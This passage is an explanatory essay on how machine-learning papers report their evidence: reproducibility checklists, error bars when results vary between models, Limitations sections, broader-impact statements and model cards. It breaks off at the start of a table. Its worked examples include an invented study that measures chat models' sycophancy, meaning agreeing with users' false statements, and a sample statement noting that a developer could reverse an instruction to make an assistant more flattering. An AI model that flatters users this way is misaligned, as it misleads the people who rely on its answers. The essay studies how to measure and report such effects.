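The answers about code are the ones that reviewers could confirm. About 40% of authors said they had provided code at submission, and for 71.5% of those papers at least one reviewer agreed. The other authors' claims may still have been true, since a reviewer can overlook a link. Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers, and they listed the accuracy of the answers as an open question.

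*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences held in 2020 and 2021. Authors answered yes 62.7% of the time. Fewer than half said they reported summary statistics such as a mean, variance or error bars, and 45.9% said they linked to code. If they overstated linking to code at the rate estimated from the NeurIPS figures, the true share would be about 33%.

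Papers with more yes answers were generally more likely to be accepted. But about 6% of submissions had a yes for every item, and at each conference their acceptance rate was 3 to 10 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspected that some of these authors had clicked through the form without considering it. They also compared the checklist answers with a manual check of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, and found higher reporting in the answers on 8 of 10 items. Some of that increase probably reflects the difference between asking authors and reading their papers. Reporting rates hardly changed across the four conferences. Only one conference had a separate item on which languages the data were in, which would have given readers some information about how widely the findings apply.

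Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* announced this change and reminded authors that misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Some authors still answered carelessly. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* found that 44.9% of the justifications for "no" in the main track were empty or no more than ten words long. In 281 of 1,809 main-track papers, authors contradicted themselves by answering no to a general question and yes to one that depended on it. For example, some said they ran no experiments and then said they had described the experimental set-up.

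An October 2026 audit of 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X conference went further and ran the code (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026, *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*). For every experimental table and figure, each paper's authors listed the command that produces it, the expected output, the tolerance for random differences and any part that outsiders could not reproduce. An AI agent then had up to 30 minutes to check each of the 133 results, and a person compared any regenerated plots with the originals.

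The agent's runs produced fresh output for 48 results and failed for the other 85. The agent judged that the authors were not at fault in 68 of the failures, for instance because they had already said that the full experiment took too long or used restricted data. Three of the successful runs revealed something that needed explaining or fixing. After human review, Dong and colleagues raised 20 issues with ten of the papers, including missing code and code that did not match the paper. All 20 were eventually closed, though in some cases nobody had confirmed the full result.

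They then repeated the audit of those ten papers three times with the authors' checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent requested action from the authors in 58.1% of its assessments with the completed checklists and 71.8% with the blank ones. Detailed checklist answers can prevent unnecessary requests, but the comparison does not show how often they also prevented justified ones.

Audits of this kind also need code to run. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the large conferences they studied, including NeurIPS. They also warned that working code may not do what the paper describes. It may, for example, train on data meant for testing. They proposed that reviewers inspect experiment logs and recompute the reported scores from saved outputs, which took five experienced reviewers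 about 5 minutes for a short script and up to an hour for a long one. If every conference adopted this, readers could be much surer that a model achieved its reported scores, but they would know no more about other models.

### The calculation behind the error bar

Suppose a team measures some effect in *m* models with *n* test questions each, and averages the results. The true effect differs from one model to another with variance τ². Within a model, the result on a single question varies around that model's true effect with variance σ². If the models and questions are independent draws, the uncertainty of the average is:

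*variance of the mean effect = τ²/m + σ²/(mn)*

The second term shrinks whenever the team adds questions, because *mn* is the total number of answers. The first contains no *n* at all. With a million questions per model the second term practically vanishes and τ²/*m* is exactly what it was. An error bar computed over questions contains only the second term. (If every model answers the same questions, as usually happens, a further term for the choice of questions belongs in the formula, and adding models does not shrink it.)

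In an invented study, a team measures sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false statement. The team compares the answers of four chat models with and without an extra instruction to correct such statements. The instruction cuts sycophantic answers by 24, 18, 6 and 4 percentage points, each with a standard error of 2 points. The average cut is 13 points.

If the team wants to describe only these four models, it can treat them as fixed. The standard error of the average is then √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²)/4, which is 1, and the 95% interval is 13 ± 1.96, or about 11 to 15. This interval correctly measures only how much the average for these four models would change with new questions of the same kind.

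If the team writes that the instruction reduces sycophancy in "chat models", it treats the four models as a sample from a wider population, and the spread between them becomes part of the uncertainty. The four results lie 11, 5, −7 and −9 points from their average of 13. Squaring these distances, adding them and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 92. The standard error of the average is √(92/4), or about 4.8. Because the team has estimated the variance from only four numbers, it must use the *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 3.18. The interval is 13 ± 15.3, or about −2 to 28.

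So the same data support a precise claim about four models but don't establish whether the average effect in the wider population is positive. The instruction helped in every model tested, but its effect was six times as large in the first as in the last. With only four models, the team can't tell how common small effects are or whether the instruction would make some models worse.

Asking more questions would not help much, because most of the variance is between models. Of the variance of 92, about 4 comes from sampling questions within each model (the standard error of 2, squared), which leaves 88 as the estimate of τ². In the formula, the between-model term is therefore 88/4 = 22, and the within-model term is only 4/4 = 1. The table shows what the team could achieve in other ways if the average and the true spread between models stayed the same.

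| Design and claim | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| Four models, claim about those four only | 11 to 15 |
| Four models, claim about the average in a wider population | −2 to 28 |
| The same, with ten times as many questions per model | −2 to 28 |
| Eight models with half as many questions each, claim about the wider population | 5 to 21 |
| Four models, prediction of the measured effect in one further model | −21 to 47 |

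The fourth row uses the same total number of questions as the original study, spread over twice as many models, and it is the only wider claim in the table whose interval excludes zero. When planning a study like this, adding another model usually helps more than adding another thousand questions. The last row matters to readers who want to use the instruction with an untested model. They care about that particular model rather than the population average, and four results that differ this much give very little information about it.

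### One model, and models nobody drew at random

If the team had tested only the first model, it would have reported a cut of 24 points, with an interval of about 20 to 28. A team that tested only the fourth would have reported a cut of 4 points, with an interval of about 0 to 8. Both intervals are correct for their own model, but they are far from overlapping, and neither team could tell from its data that the other result was possible.

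No statistical method can estimate the variance between models, τ², from a single model, because the estimate requires dividing by *m* − 1, which is then zero. The team can only assume a value. When it presents the ordinary error bar as support for a claim about chat models, it in effect assumes that τ² is zero. It could instead assume a larger value, as Yarkoni did for videos, and justify it from other studies. If τ² is 88, as in the four-model study, the interval around 24 widens to roughly 5 to 43.

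Even with several models, the wider interval assumes that the models are independent random draws from a population, which is almost never true. Researchers pick models that are popular, affordable or already installed. Nobody has a list of all chat models to draw from, and many models that readers will care about do not exist yet. Models from the same developer may also share training data and methods, so two of them provide less information than two unrelated models.

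Suppose the first two models in the sycophancy study came from one developer and the last two from another. The team then has something closer to two observations, with averages of 21 and 5 points. The same calculation with *m* = 2 gives an interval of about −89 to 115, which extends beyond the largest possible change. Two developers are too few to support a statistical claim about developers in general.

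The team could also offer a written explanation for the same pattern. The second developer may have already trained its models to correct users, which would have left the instruction less to change and would explain the small effects. The team could then say that it expects a large cut in models without such training and a small one in models with it. It should add that it thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and that the explanation could be tested on a third developer's models. The interval of −2 to 28 is still worth reporting beside this argument because it shows how little the four measurements alone support the general claim.

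## Writing a mandatory Limitations section

The main conferences in natural language processing, unlike NeurIPS, require a separate Limitations section, and nearly every author now includes one. In most of these sections, authors mention scope, but they typically list what they didn't test without saying what results they would expect.

### The rule

ACL Rolling Review currently requires every long or short paper to have a section titled "Limitations" at the end, before the references. The section does not count towards the limit of eight pages for a long paper or four for a short one. If it is missing, the organisers reject the paper without review. Before the December 2023 submission cycle, the section was optional at ACL Rolling Review, although the EMNLP conference had required it since 2022 and the ACL conference since 2023.

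Authors may use the section only to discuss the limitations of work they present in the main text. The organisers reserve the right to reject papers that put extra content there, and ACL Rolling Review's list of checks for authors allows "strictly no new experiments, figures or analysis". Suppose a team writing a constraint on generality tried its method on one extra model and wants to give the result as a reason to expect the method to work elsewhere. The team has to report the extra test in the main text, where space is limited, and can then state its expectation under Limitations and refer back to the test.

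At NeurIPS, authors can discuss limitations anywhere in the paper and still answer yes to the checklist's second item. Smith, Amershi and colleagues wrote in *REAL ML* (2022) that they knew of no major machine learning venue that required a separate limitations section. Without one, limitations are harder to find. When Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues collected limitations from NeurIPS papers for *BAGELS* (2025), they had to search papers without such a section for the word "limitation", which also picked up unrelated sentences.

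### What authors disclose

In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) analysed the Limitations sections of 16,067 papers from ACL and EMNLP between 2020 and 2025. One language model split each section into short passages. A second, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the passages with codes such as "Scope Limitation" or "Data Scarcity" and could propose new codes for the researchers to accept or reject. The list grew from 18 kinds of limitation to 40, plus codes for passages that state no limitation, such as plans for future work.

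To check the labels, two or three of the researchers independently coded each of 150 papers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.644 among the people and 0.647 when they counted the model as another coder, so the model disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with one another. The researchers then settled their differences and compared the model with the agreed labels. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found, was 0.801. For scope limitations alone, alpha was 0.637 among the people and 0.717 between the model and the agreed labels. With agreement at this level, coding errors could explain a change of a few percentage points from one year to the next, but they are unlikely to explain a doubling.

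Fewer than 10% of papers had a limitations section before the rule. At EMNLP 2022, the first conference to require one, 97.8% did, and at EMNLP 2025 all of them did. Thaeprasit and colleagues found 95 papers without the section among the 15,944 accepted under the rule. Fifty of these discussed limitations elsewhere, and the other 45 did not.

The share of limitations sections that contained a scope limitation rose from about 30% in 2020 to more than 65% by 2025. Thaeprasit and colleagues define a scope limitation as a boundary that researchers set deliberately, such as the languages or model sizes they excluded. Over the same period, authors became less likely to report constraints built into their method. Scope limitations became more common than these method constraints at almost exactly the time of EMNLP 2022.

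Thaeprasit and colleagues warn that the rule may not have caused this change, because researchers were rapidly adopting large language models in the same period. When teams move from training their own small systems to testing models built by others, they have less to say about system design and more reason to say which models they tested. The baseline is also a problem. The study's counts and percentages imply that only about 77 papers from 2020 had a section to analyse, compared with more than 6,200 from 2025. The researchers who wrote those 77 sections did so by choice, so they may have differed from those who were later required to write one.

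Limits on the models tested were the fastest-growing kind of scope limitation. They appeared in 1.3% of sections in 2020, 11.0% in 2022 and 17.5% in 2025, although the share has hardly changed since 2024. This category covers both model size and model family, and includes cases where authors say they left out large or closed models because they lacked computing power. Some papers that did not mention such a limit had no need to, for instance because they present a dataset.

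Authors say less about the other things a constraints-on-generality statement covers. In 2025, 14.6% of sections mentioned a restricted range of tasks and 13.2% a restricted range of languages, which correspond roughly to the materials in a psychology study. On procedure, 9.5% mentioned testing in only a restricted way, such as by prompting alone. Over all six years, only 2.0% said that results depended on the wording of prompts, and 2.3% that a model or dataset would become less useful with time. Authors may have made similar points in passages with other labels. Still, anyone who tests a commercial chat model with one set of prompts in one month should probably mention both facts, and few Limitations sections offer an example of how to do so.

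Authors have unlimited space for Limitations sections, but the median length has stayed at around 140 to 150 words since the sections became mandatory. The average number of different limitations in a section rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025. That leaves fewer than 50 words for each limitation, so authors can name an untested model but have little room to explain what they expect of it.

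Limitations sections are also much alike across research areas. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared 29 areas on 40 kinds of limitation and found a significant difference from the average in only 32 of the 1,160 combinations. This could mean that researchers in different areas face the same problems or that they have learned the same phrases, but the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Papers written entirely at large companies mentioned scope limitations less often than papers with no authors from such companies (56.6% against 63.6%). Companies can afford to test more models, which might explain the gap, but Thaeprasit and colleagues did not examine this.

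### Limitations presented as future work

Authors often discuss future work right after stating a limitation. Among the passages that came directly after a limitation and did not state another one, 40.2% were about future work, compared with 32.8% by chance, which Thaeprasit and colleagues estimated by shuffling the order of the passages within each paper 2,000 times. Another 19.7% gave a reason for the limitation, compared with 17.0% by chance. They call this pattern a "soft landing", since it may make the limitation seem less serious. When authors admitted that their method did worse than others, a statement about its strong results came immediately before the admission 23.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% by chance. These figures describe only the order of the passages, so they do not show that authors intended to soften what they admitted.

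Some authors leave out the limitation. In 2025, 90 papers (1.4%) had a Limitations section in which the model found no limitation. Thaeprasit and colleagues read these papers and found that some sections mentioned a limitation only as a plan, such as extending the work beyond the two cases studied. Readers can infer that the study covered only two cases, but not whether the authors expect different results in a third. Authors can avoid this by stating the limit first ("We tested only English and German"), then whether they expect the results to hold beyond it, and the plan last, if at all.

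One common definition of a limitation may encourage this habit. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025), whose taxonomy Thaeprasit and colleagues used to build their codes, requires a limitation to affect the validity, generalizability or reliability of the findings and to be "actionable", meaning that it concerns something the researchers could take concrete steps to improve. A constraint on generality is not always actionable. If a technique helps only small models, no further experiment will change that, and an author who looks only for things to improve may not think to report it.

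### Why "may not generalize to larger models" is not a constraint

Thaeprasit and colleagues give "our findings may not generalize to larger models" as typical wording for a limit on the models tested. To see what it leaves out, consider an invented study in which a team adds an instruction to check the arithmetic before answering. The team tests three models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the instruction reduces the error rate by 12, 9 and 5 percentage points. Under Limitations, the team writes:

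"We tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and our findings may not generalize to larger models."

Like "We tested only one model", this sentence is consistent with any later result, whether the instruction cuts a 70-billion-parameter model's errors by 10 points or has no effect on them. It doesn't help someone decide whether to use the instruction with a large model. It also doesn't mention models of the same size from other developers, so a reader might assume the finding applies to all of them.

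The team could write this instead:

"We expect the instruction to help less as models in this family get larger, and to reduce errors by less than 2 points at 70 billion parameters. Most of the errors it removed were slips in carrying digits, which the largest model already made less often (Section 5). We expect small models from other developers to benefit if they make the same slips, but we have not tested any."

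A 10-point reduction in the large model would now count against the team's claim. The explanation also allows a second test, since it implies that a large model that still makes carrying slips should benefit from the instruction. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, so the team is right to present all this as an expectation. The team also put its error analysis in Section 5, because the Limitations section can't include new analysis.

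When the ACL conference introduced its own rule, in the call for papers for its 2023 meeting (ACL's *Main Conference*, 2022), the organisers asked for something close to this. They told authors that merely mentioning that results were "for English only" was probably not what they expected, and that it was much better to say that a method works mostly for languages with limited morphology, like English, where words change form relatively little. The second statement names the property the result depends on. It implies that the method will do worse in Finnish or Turkish, where a single noun can have dozens of forms, and anyone with suitable data can check. The organisers did not ask authors to justify the claim, so an author could still guess. The passage on limitations in the current ACL Rolling Review call has no comparable example, so an author who reads only that passage will not learn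 that the organisers once considered "English only" a poor answer.

### What authors leave out

Omissions are hard to study because a researcher needs some other source for what the authors should have said. One such source is the rest of the paper. For *LimGen*, Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra (2024) collected 4,068 papers from ACL, EMNLP and EACL and read 60 of them closely. They judged the stated limitations fully relevant to the paper in 37 cases, partly relevant in 20 and irrelevant in 3. Many authors presented plans for future work as limitations. The limitations concerned the method in 41 papers, the data in 22, the experimental set-up in 17 and the evaluation in 7, with some papers counted more than once.

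Faizullah and colleagues also asked whether a reader could have deduced the limitations from the rest of the paper. They found that a reader could have done so for only 12 of the 60, partly for 35 and not at all for 13. This is a good argument for having the section, since authors evidently use it to disclose things that readers would otherwise miss. But it also means reviewers can't rely on the main text to find limitations that the section omits. The choice of models is an exception, because the description of the experiments usually lists them.

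Peer reviews are another source of limitations. In *BAGELS*, Al Azher and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to extract limitations from NeurIPS papers of 2021 and 2022 and, for 2,802 of them, from the published reviews as well. On average, they extracted 8 limitations from a paper and 10 from its reviews. Three graduate students checked 100 of the extracted limitations and confirmed that between 92 and 98 of them came from the source. The study doesn't report how many of the reviewers' points were already in the papers, so the averages alone don't show that authors left anything out.

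Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, later did the same for 2,700 NeurIPS papers from 2022 and 2023. They extracted 6 or 7 limitations from the average paper and another 10 to 12 from its reviews, then used a language model to merge the two lists and remove duplicates. The merged lists contain 51,300 limitations, or 19 per paper, which is as many as there would be if the two lists had nothing in common. Either authors and reviewers mostly raised different points, or the model missed duplicates. The people who checked the merged lists looked for anything the model had added, but not for duplicates it had missed.

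Even if the lists barely overlap, the difference is only a rough guide to what authors conceal or overlook. Each paper's several reviewers will think of more points than one team does. The model was also told to collect every weakness that reviewers mentioned, and a missing comparison, for example, does not necessarily limit what the paper found. The authors may have fixed some problems before publication. Neither study counted how many of the reviewers' points concerned the choice of models, so there is still no estimate of how often authors leave out limits on scope that a reviewer would notice.

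### Finding and wording limitations with REAL ML

Smith and colleagues worked with 30 researchers to develop REAL ML, a set of guided exercises for writing about limitations. They first interviewed 20 machine learning researchers, who each used a draft to look for new limitations in one of their own papers. They then interviewed six people who knew machine learning but were experts in areas such as psychology, social science or research ethics. Finally, four more researchers used a nearly finished version by themselves on papers they were still writing.

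Interview participants described several obstacles besides the fear of rejection. They did not agree on what a limitation is. Some thought that all research has limitations, while others saw them as a sign of bad work. Junior researchers found limitations hard to recognise, partly because so few published papers discussed them, and two had heard from their advisers that they listed too many. Authors short of space did not know whether to discuss one limitation in depth or several briefly, and some wanted a "Richter scale" to rank them by severity. Reviewers also place a high value on general results. One participant said, "you want to overemphasize your generalizability", even when the work is not really that general.

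Participants also disagreed about whether to mention things that nobody has tested, which Simons and colleagues call known unknowns and include in their statement. One wanted authors to make every "I don't know" explicit, along with the conditions under which they do know. Another objected that speculative warnings can last for decades without evidence, citing advice to pregnant women that later turned out to be groundless. That objection is fair against a long list of everything that might matter, but it has less force against a short list of factors the authors have some reason to suspect, especially if they state the reason.

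The tool has four activities, which together take at least an hour and three quarters.

1. For about 15 minutes, authors think about where limitations could have come from. The sources are constraints outside their control, such as time or computing power, unforeseen problems, and their own decisions. A list of nine decision points runs from the make-up of the research team to the choice of datasets and metrics. Authors then read through seven types of limitation, including generalizability, robustness and reproducibility.
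2. For about 30 minutes, they list the limitations in a worksheet and give the type and source of each.
3. For about 10 minutes per limitation, they consider what they could have done differently, and what reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and the people affected need to know.
4. For about 25 minutes, they turn the worksheet into a draft.

Smith and colleagues tried the two parts of the first activity, sources of limitations and types of limitations, in both orders. Participants who began with types stuck too closely to the examples, while those who began with sources remembered why they had made each decision and came up with more limitations of their own. The list of decision points has no separate entry for the choice of models, so an author who studies existing language models should add one.

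For generalizability, the tool asks how far the results hold in different contexts, how broadly or narrowly readers should interpret the claims, and how widely the approach applies across domains. The second question is the most useful for scope, because an author can answer it only by considering the wording of the claim. The team in the arithmetic study might complete one row of the worksheet like this:

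| Column in the worksheet | Entry for the arithmetic study |
|---|---|
| Limitation | We tested three models from one family, the largest with 8 billion parameters |
| Type | Generalizability |
| Source | Too little computing power for larger models; our own decision to use one family |
| Alternatives | Testing the two smaller sizes in two families would have cost less, but we would have learned nothing about the 8-billion size |
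| What people should know | Users of much larger models should expect little benefit; researchers should try a second family next |

The last column helps most to turn a limitation into a constraint, because an author must make a prediction to tell users what to expect. However, the worksheet has no column for the evidence behind that prediction, or for the full set of models to which the finding should apply. In one of the tool's examples, paid online workers labelled comments as toxic, and the suggested text restricts the study's claims to those workers' views of toxicity. This is honest and much clearer than "may not generalize", but it does not identify whose views might be similar. An author who wants a constraint on generality has to add two more columns, one for where the result should hold and one for the reason.

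Smith and colleagues advise authors drafting the section to begin with what they know and to mark speculation clearly, for example with "we hypothesize". If space is short, authors should choose the limitations that most affect the validity of their findings and put the rest in an appendix. ACL Rolling Review sets no length limit for the section, so authors there can instead order the limitations by how much they affect validity.

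There is little evidence that the tool improves what people write. All four researchers who tried it on their own agreed that they felt better prepared to write about their limitations. But they worked at the same institutions as the tool's designers or collaborated with people there, and nobody compared their drafts with drafts written without it. Smith and colleagues say it needs a larger evaluation. Several of the interviewees wished they had used something like it earlier, because they would have designed their studies differently. The arithmetic team, for example, might have noticed before running anything that all three of its models came from one developer, and could then have replaced one.

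## Broader-impact statements and model cards

An author can complete a broader-impact statement by describing benefits in untested systems, because neither NeurIPS nor ICML asks for evidence that the result would hold there. A model card describes in much more detail where a model works and fails, but it covers only that model, whereas a constraints-on-generality statement covers a finding and all the models where it should hold.

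### From the 2020 mandate to item 10

NeurIPS required a broader-impact statement in 2020. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes the official instructions as sparse. Authors had to cover ethical aspects and future societal consequences, positive and negative, in a section that did not count towards the page limit. Authors who foresaw no consequences could say so in one sentence. NeurIPS said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds, so authors could not be sure whether a frank statement might hurt their chances of acceptance.

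A year later, NeurIPS dropped the separate statement. According to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), the 2021 chairs had concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors reported in a new checklist whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts, and they could put that discussion wherever they liked. The discussion now took up space in the paper itself, and although NeurIPS allowed an extra page for it, authors could use that page for something else. For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS again told authors that they did not need a section titled "broader impacts".

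The current question, item 10, has two versions. In the template, authors state whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reprints the template with its answers. NeurIPS asks only about negative impacts on its guidelines page, and only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". "Scope" here means the paper's subject, not the set of cases its findings cover. An author who follows the template satisfies both versions.

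The NeurIPS guidelines say authors should point out any "direct path" to a negative application. A team that improves image generators might mention deepfakes, but a team with a generic method for training neural networks need not. The guidelines also suggest considering harms from a system that works correctly, from one that gives wrong results in its intended use, and from misuse. Considering wrong results comes closest to considering generality, since an author has to imagine conditions in which the system fails. However, a general warning that classifiers make mistakes is enough to answer yes on the checklist. The "direct path" test concerns how closely the research connects to an application, so a paper can pass or fail it whether or not its result would hold there.

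ICML still requires a separate impact statement, which goes before the references and doesn't count toward the page limit. If a paper's consequences are well established for machine learning in general, authors may copy a stock sentence about many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." ICML encourages authors to consider whether their paper needs more, because ethics reviewers will see the statement if anyone flags the paper.

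ICML's stock impact statement is unfalsifiable, unlike the psychologists' stock sentence about untested features of a study, which later results can contradict. Some papers leave the section unwritten. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint about agents that build their own software tools, still has the template's instructions where its impact statement should be, including the stock sentence in quotation marks.

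### What authors wrote in 2020

Two studies examined the statements from the one year in which NeurIPS required them. Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements from accepted papers in random order and grouped passages into themes, stopping at 300, when further statements added little new. Of the impacts they counted, efficiency was the most common (30% of statements), followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21.3%) and privacy (19.3%).

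Generalizability appeared in 46 statements (15.3%). Authors generally presented it as a benefit, meaning that their method could handle more kinds of problems. One team noted a drawback, since a method that extends to more applications can also threaten privacy in more of them. Authors could advertise wide applicability in an impact statement without having to justify it.

Some statements did contain useful information about scope. One paper on polygenic scores, which estimate a person's genetic risk of a disease, noted that most of the underlying studies had covered people of European ancestry, so the scores are more accurate for them and could widen health disparities. This statement identifies a population for which the scores work less well and explains why, which is most of what a constraints-on-generality statement needs. Other statements warned that a paper's guarantees held only if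 certain assumptions were correct. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many statements included warnings like these.

They also found many less informative patterns. Some authors described only benefits, and others added a brief caveat at the end, for example that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses. In 9% of the statements, authors argued that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 10%, authors acknowledged that their work was theoretical but described possible or indirect consequences.

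Ashurst and colleagues analyzed all 1,898 statements, mostly by counting words. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in the paper that introduced GPT-3, had 4,337 words. The researchers also read every statement of 60 words or fewer and judged that 185 authors or teams (10%) had in effect opted out. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications.

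On average, synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement, synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, and synonyms of "limitation" 0.6 times. 63% of statements had no synonym of "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues called these counts a crude proxy. The share of statements that discussed limits could be higher than 37%, because an author can describe a limit on a result without using any such word, as the polygenic-score paper shows. It could also be lower, because those words may refer to something else.

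Ashurst and colleagues blamed the uneven quality partly on incentives. The statement was compulsory but had no quality standard, and in a survey they cite, just under half of the authors spent less than an hour on it. They also cautioned against judging the requirement by its first year, when authors had little guidance and few examples. There seem to be no comparable studies of answers to item 10 or of ICML's statements. Ashurst and colleagues had predicted that the checklist would make such studies harder, because authors could spread the discussion of impacts through the paper.

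### How an impact claim can outrun the tests

An answer to item 10 can describe benefits at a much larger scale than the paper tested. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) reports experiments on synthetic data and MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. It lists as a positive impact that practitioners could understand training configurations with less compute "as compute budgets scale". The method may well work on much larger networks, but item 10 does not require a reason to think so. The paper answers n/a, which under the template means that the work has no societal impact, although its justification describes one. The right answer was no, because the paper discusses benefits but no harms.

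*ImmuVis* (2026) presents a model for imaging mass cytometry, a technique that maps proteins in tissue samples. The paper answers yes to the broader-impacts question and says that the model could contribute to diagnosis if the technique spreads from research to clinics. It relies on the model's calibrated uncertainty as a safeguard and foresees no direct negative impacts. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But a model can be calibrated on the images its developers tested and not on images from another hospital, in which case doctors could trust a wrong answer. NeurIPS describes this kind of harm, where a system gives wrong results in its intended use. The answer would have been more useful if it had said which laboratories and tissues the calibration should extend to.

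By contrast, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) reports no known direct path from its theory to a specific societal impact, beyond the general effects of progress in the field. This short statement stays within what the paper supports.

The sycophancy study from the discussion of error bars shows how an author could answer item 10 fully and still overreach. The team found that an instruction cut sycophantic answers by 24, 18, 6 and 4 percentage points in four chat models. It might write:

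"Our method could protect patients, students and voters from comforting falsehoods by making AI assistants more honest. A malicious developer could also make an assistant more flattering by reversing the instruction."

The passage covers a benefit and a harm, so the team can answer yes. It also treats the result as true of AI assistants in general and extends it to medicine, education and politics. Item 1 of the checklist does not clearly apply, because it concerns claims in the abstract and introduction, and this passage could be on the last page. A more careful version would be:

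"We have not tested the instruction in assistants that give medical advice. If it works there, it could reduce false reassurance. In two of our four models it removed only 4 and 6 points, so developers who adopt it without testing may wrongly believe they have solved the problem."

This version is conditional on the result holding in a new setting, and it derives the possible harm from the variation between models.

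Speculation in impact statements is largely justified when it warns of harm, because authors who mention only what they have shown will probably miss most of the harms worth preventing. For example, a team that gets one chat model to reveal private data has good reason to alert the developers of other models, who can check for themselves. One documented case is enough to warn that something may happen elsewhere, but not to promise that a benefit will appear elsewhere, and people who believe the promise may adopt the method without checking. Authors can include both kinds of speculation if they say which systems they tested and make their claims about other systems conditional.

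### The fields of a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each trained model. They were responding to cases in which users discovered a model's faults only after its release. Commercial face recognition systems, for example, had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. Someone choosing a model had no standard way to learn about such problems beforehand.

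The model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues begins with basic details, including the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones. Under intended use, the developer lists the main purposes and users, then the out-of-scope uses, meaning those that people might try but should not. Mitchell and colleagues compared these entries to warning labels on toys. In one of their examples, the model is not for use on texts shorter than 100 tokens.

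The next section, on factors, covers conditions that may change how well the model performs, including the groups of people in the data, the instruments that captured it (such as a particular camera) and the environment (such as poor light). The developer lists the relevant factors, which could foreseeably affect performance, and the evaluation factors, for which the card reports results. If the two lists differ, the developer should explain why.

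The comparison between the factors a model card lists as relevant and those it evaluates is the closest the card comes to the known unknowns in a constraints-on-generality statement. In a sample card for a smile detector, the relevant factors include age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity. The card reports results only for age and gender, because the test set of celebrity photographs had no labels for the rest. Readers can see that the developers considered skin type relevant but did not measure the detector's errors by it.

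A model card should break results down by each factor and by combinations of factors. When Mitchell and colleagues did this for the smile detector, they found that a much higher share of its "smiling" verdicts were wrong for older men than for the other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. They also wanted model cards to include confidence intervals, an account of the test data, as much information about the training data as the developer can release, and sections on ethics and remaining caveats.

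A second sample card, for a tool that scores online comments for toxicity, shows why the version matters. The first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". By the fifth version, the tool's results were much more even across identity terms, so citing the first result as a fact about the tool in general would have been wrong. Mitchell and colleagues therefore called for a new card with every release.

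"Model Cards for Model Reporting" concedes that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it. The paper says the format is unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised enough to prevent misleading reports of results, and it recommends outside audits as well.

### Limits on a model and limits on a finding

Several fields of a model card resemble parts of a constraints-on-generality statement, but an author would need to add to each one before it could limit which models a finding applies to.

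| Field in the model card | What the developer states | What a generality statement would add |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model the results describe | Which other models should show the same result, and why |
| Intended uses | The tasks the developer had in mind | The class of tasks that the tested ones represent |
| Out-of-scope uses | What users should not do with the model | Where the finding should fail, and the reason |
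| Relevant and evaluation factors | Conditions that may matter, and those tested | Which untested conditions could change the finding |
| Disaggregated results | Performance for each group or condition | Whether the same differences should appear in other models |

The smile detector's card supports the claim that this detector often wrongly labels older men as smiling, but not that smile detectors in general do, because others may have been trained on different photographs. To support the broader claim, a researcher could test more detectors or propose a reason for the error, such as a lack of older men in the celebrity photographs used for training. The proposed reason would be a constraint on generality, because it implies that a detector trained on a more balanced collection should not have the problem.

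Out-of-scope uses need particular care because they are instructions to users, not always predictions about performance. The smile detector's card rules out detecting emotions and states that the people who labelled the photographs judged appearance, not feeling, which is a reason to expect failure. The toxicity card rules out judgments about specific individuals, which the tool might make accurately but which its developers did not intend. If a developer gives no reason for ruling out a use, a reader cannot tell whether the model failed at it, nobody tried it, or the developer objects to it on other grounds. Developers could fix this by adding a few words of explanation to each entry.

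In principle, readers could combine many model cards to learn about models in general. If twenty developers reported errors by age and gender on the same photographs, a researcher could estimate how much those errors vary between models, which no single card can show. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that potential users would compare cards in a similar way when choosing a model. However, most developers do not fill in the evaluation fields that these comparisons require.

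### Which fields developers fill in

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) report the largest audit of model cards so far in *What's documented in AI?*. They examined Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, as it stood in October 2022. Of 74,970 model repositories, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Software searched each card for keywords that indicated the standard sections.

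| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
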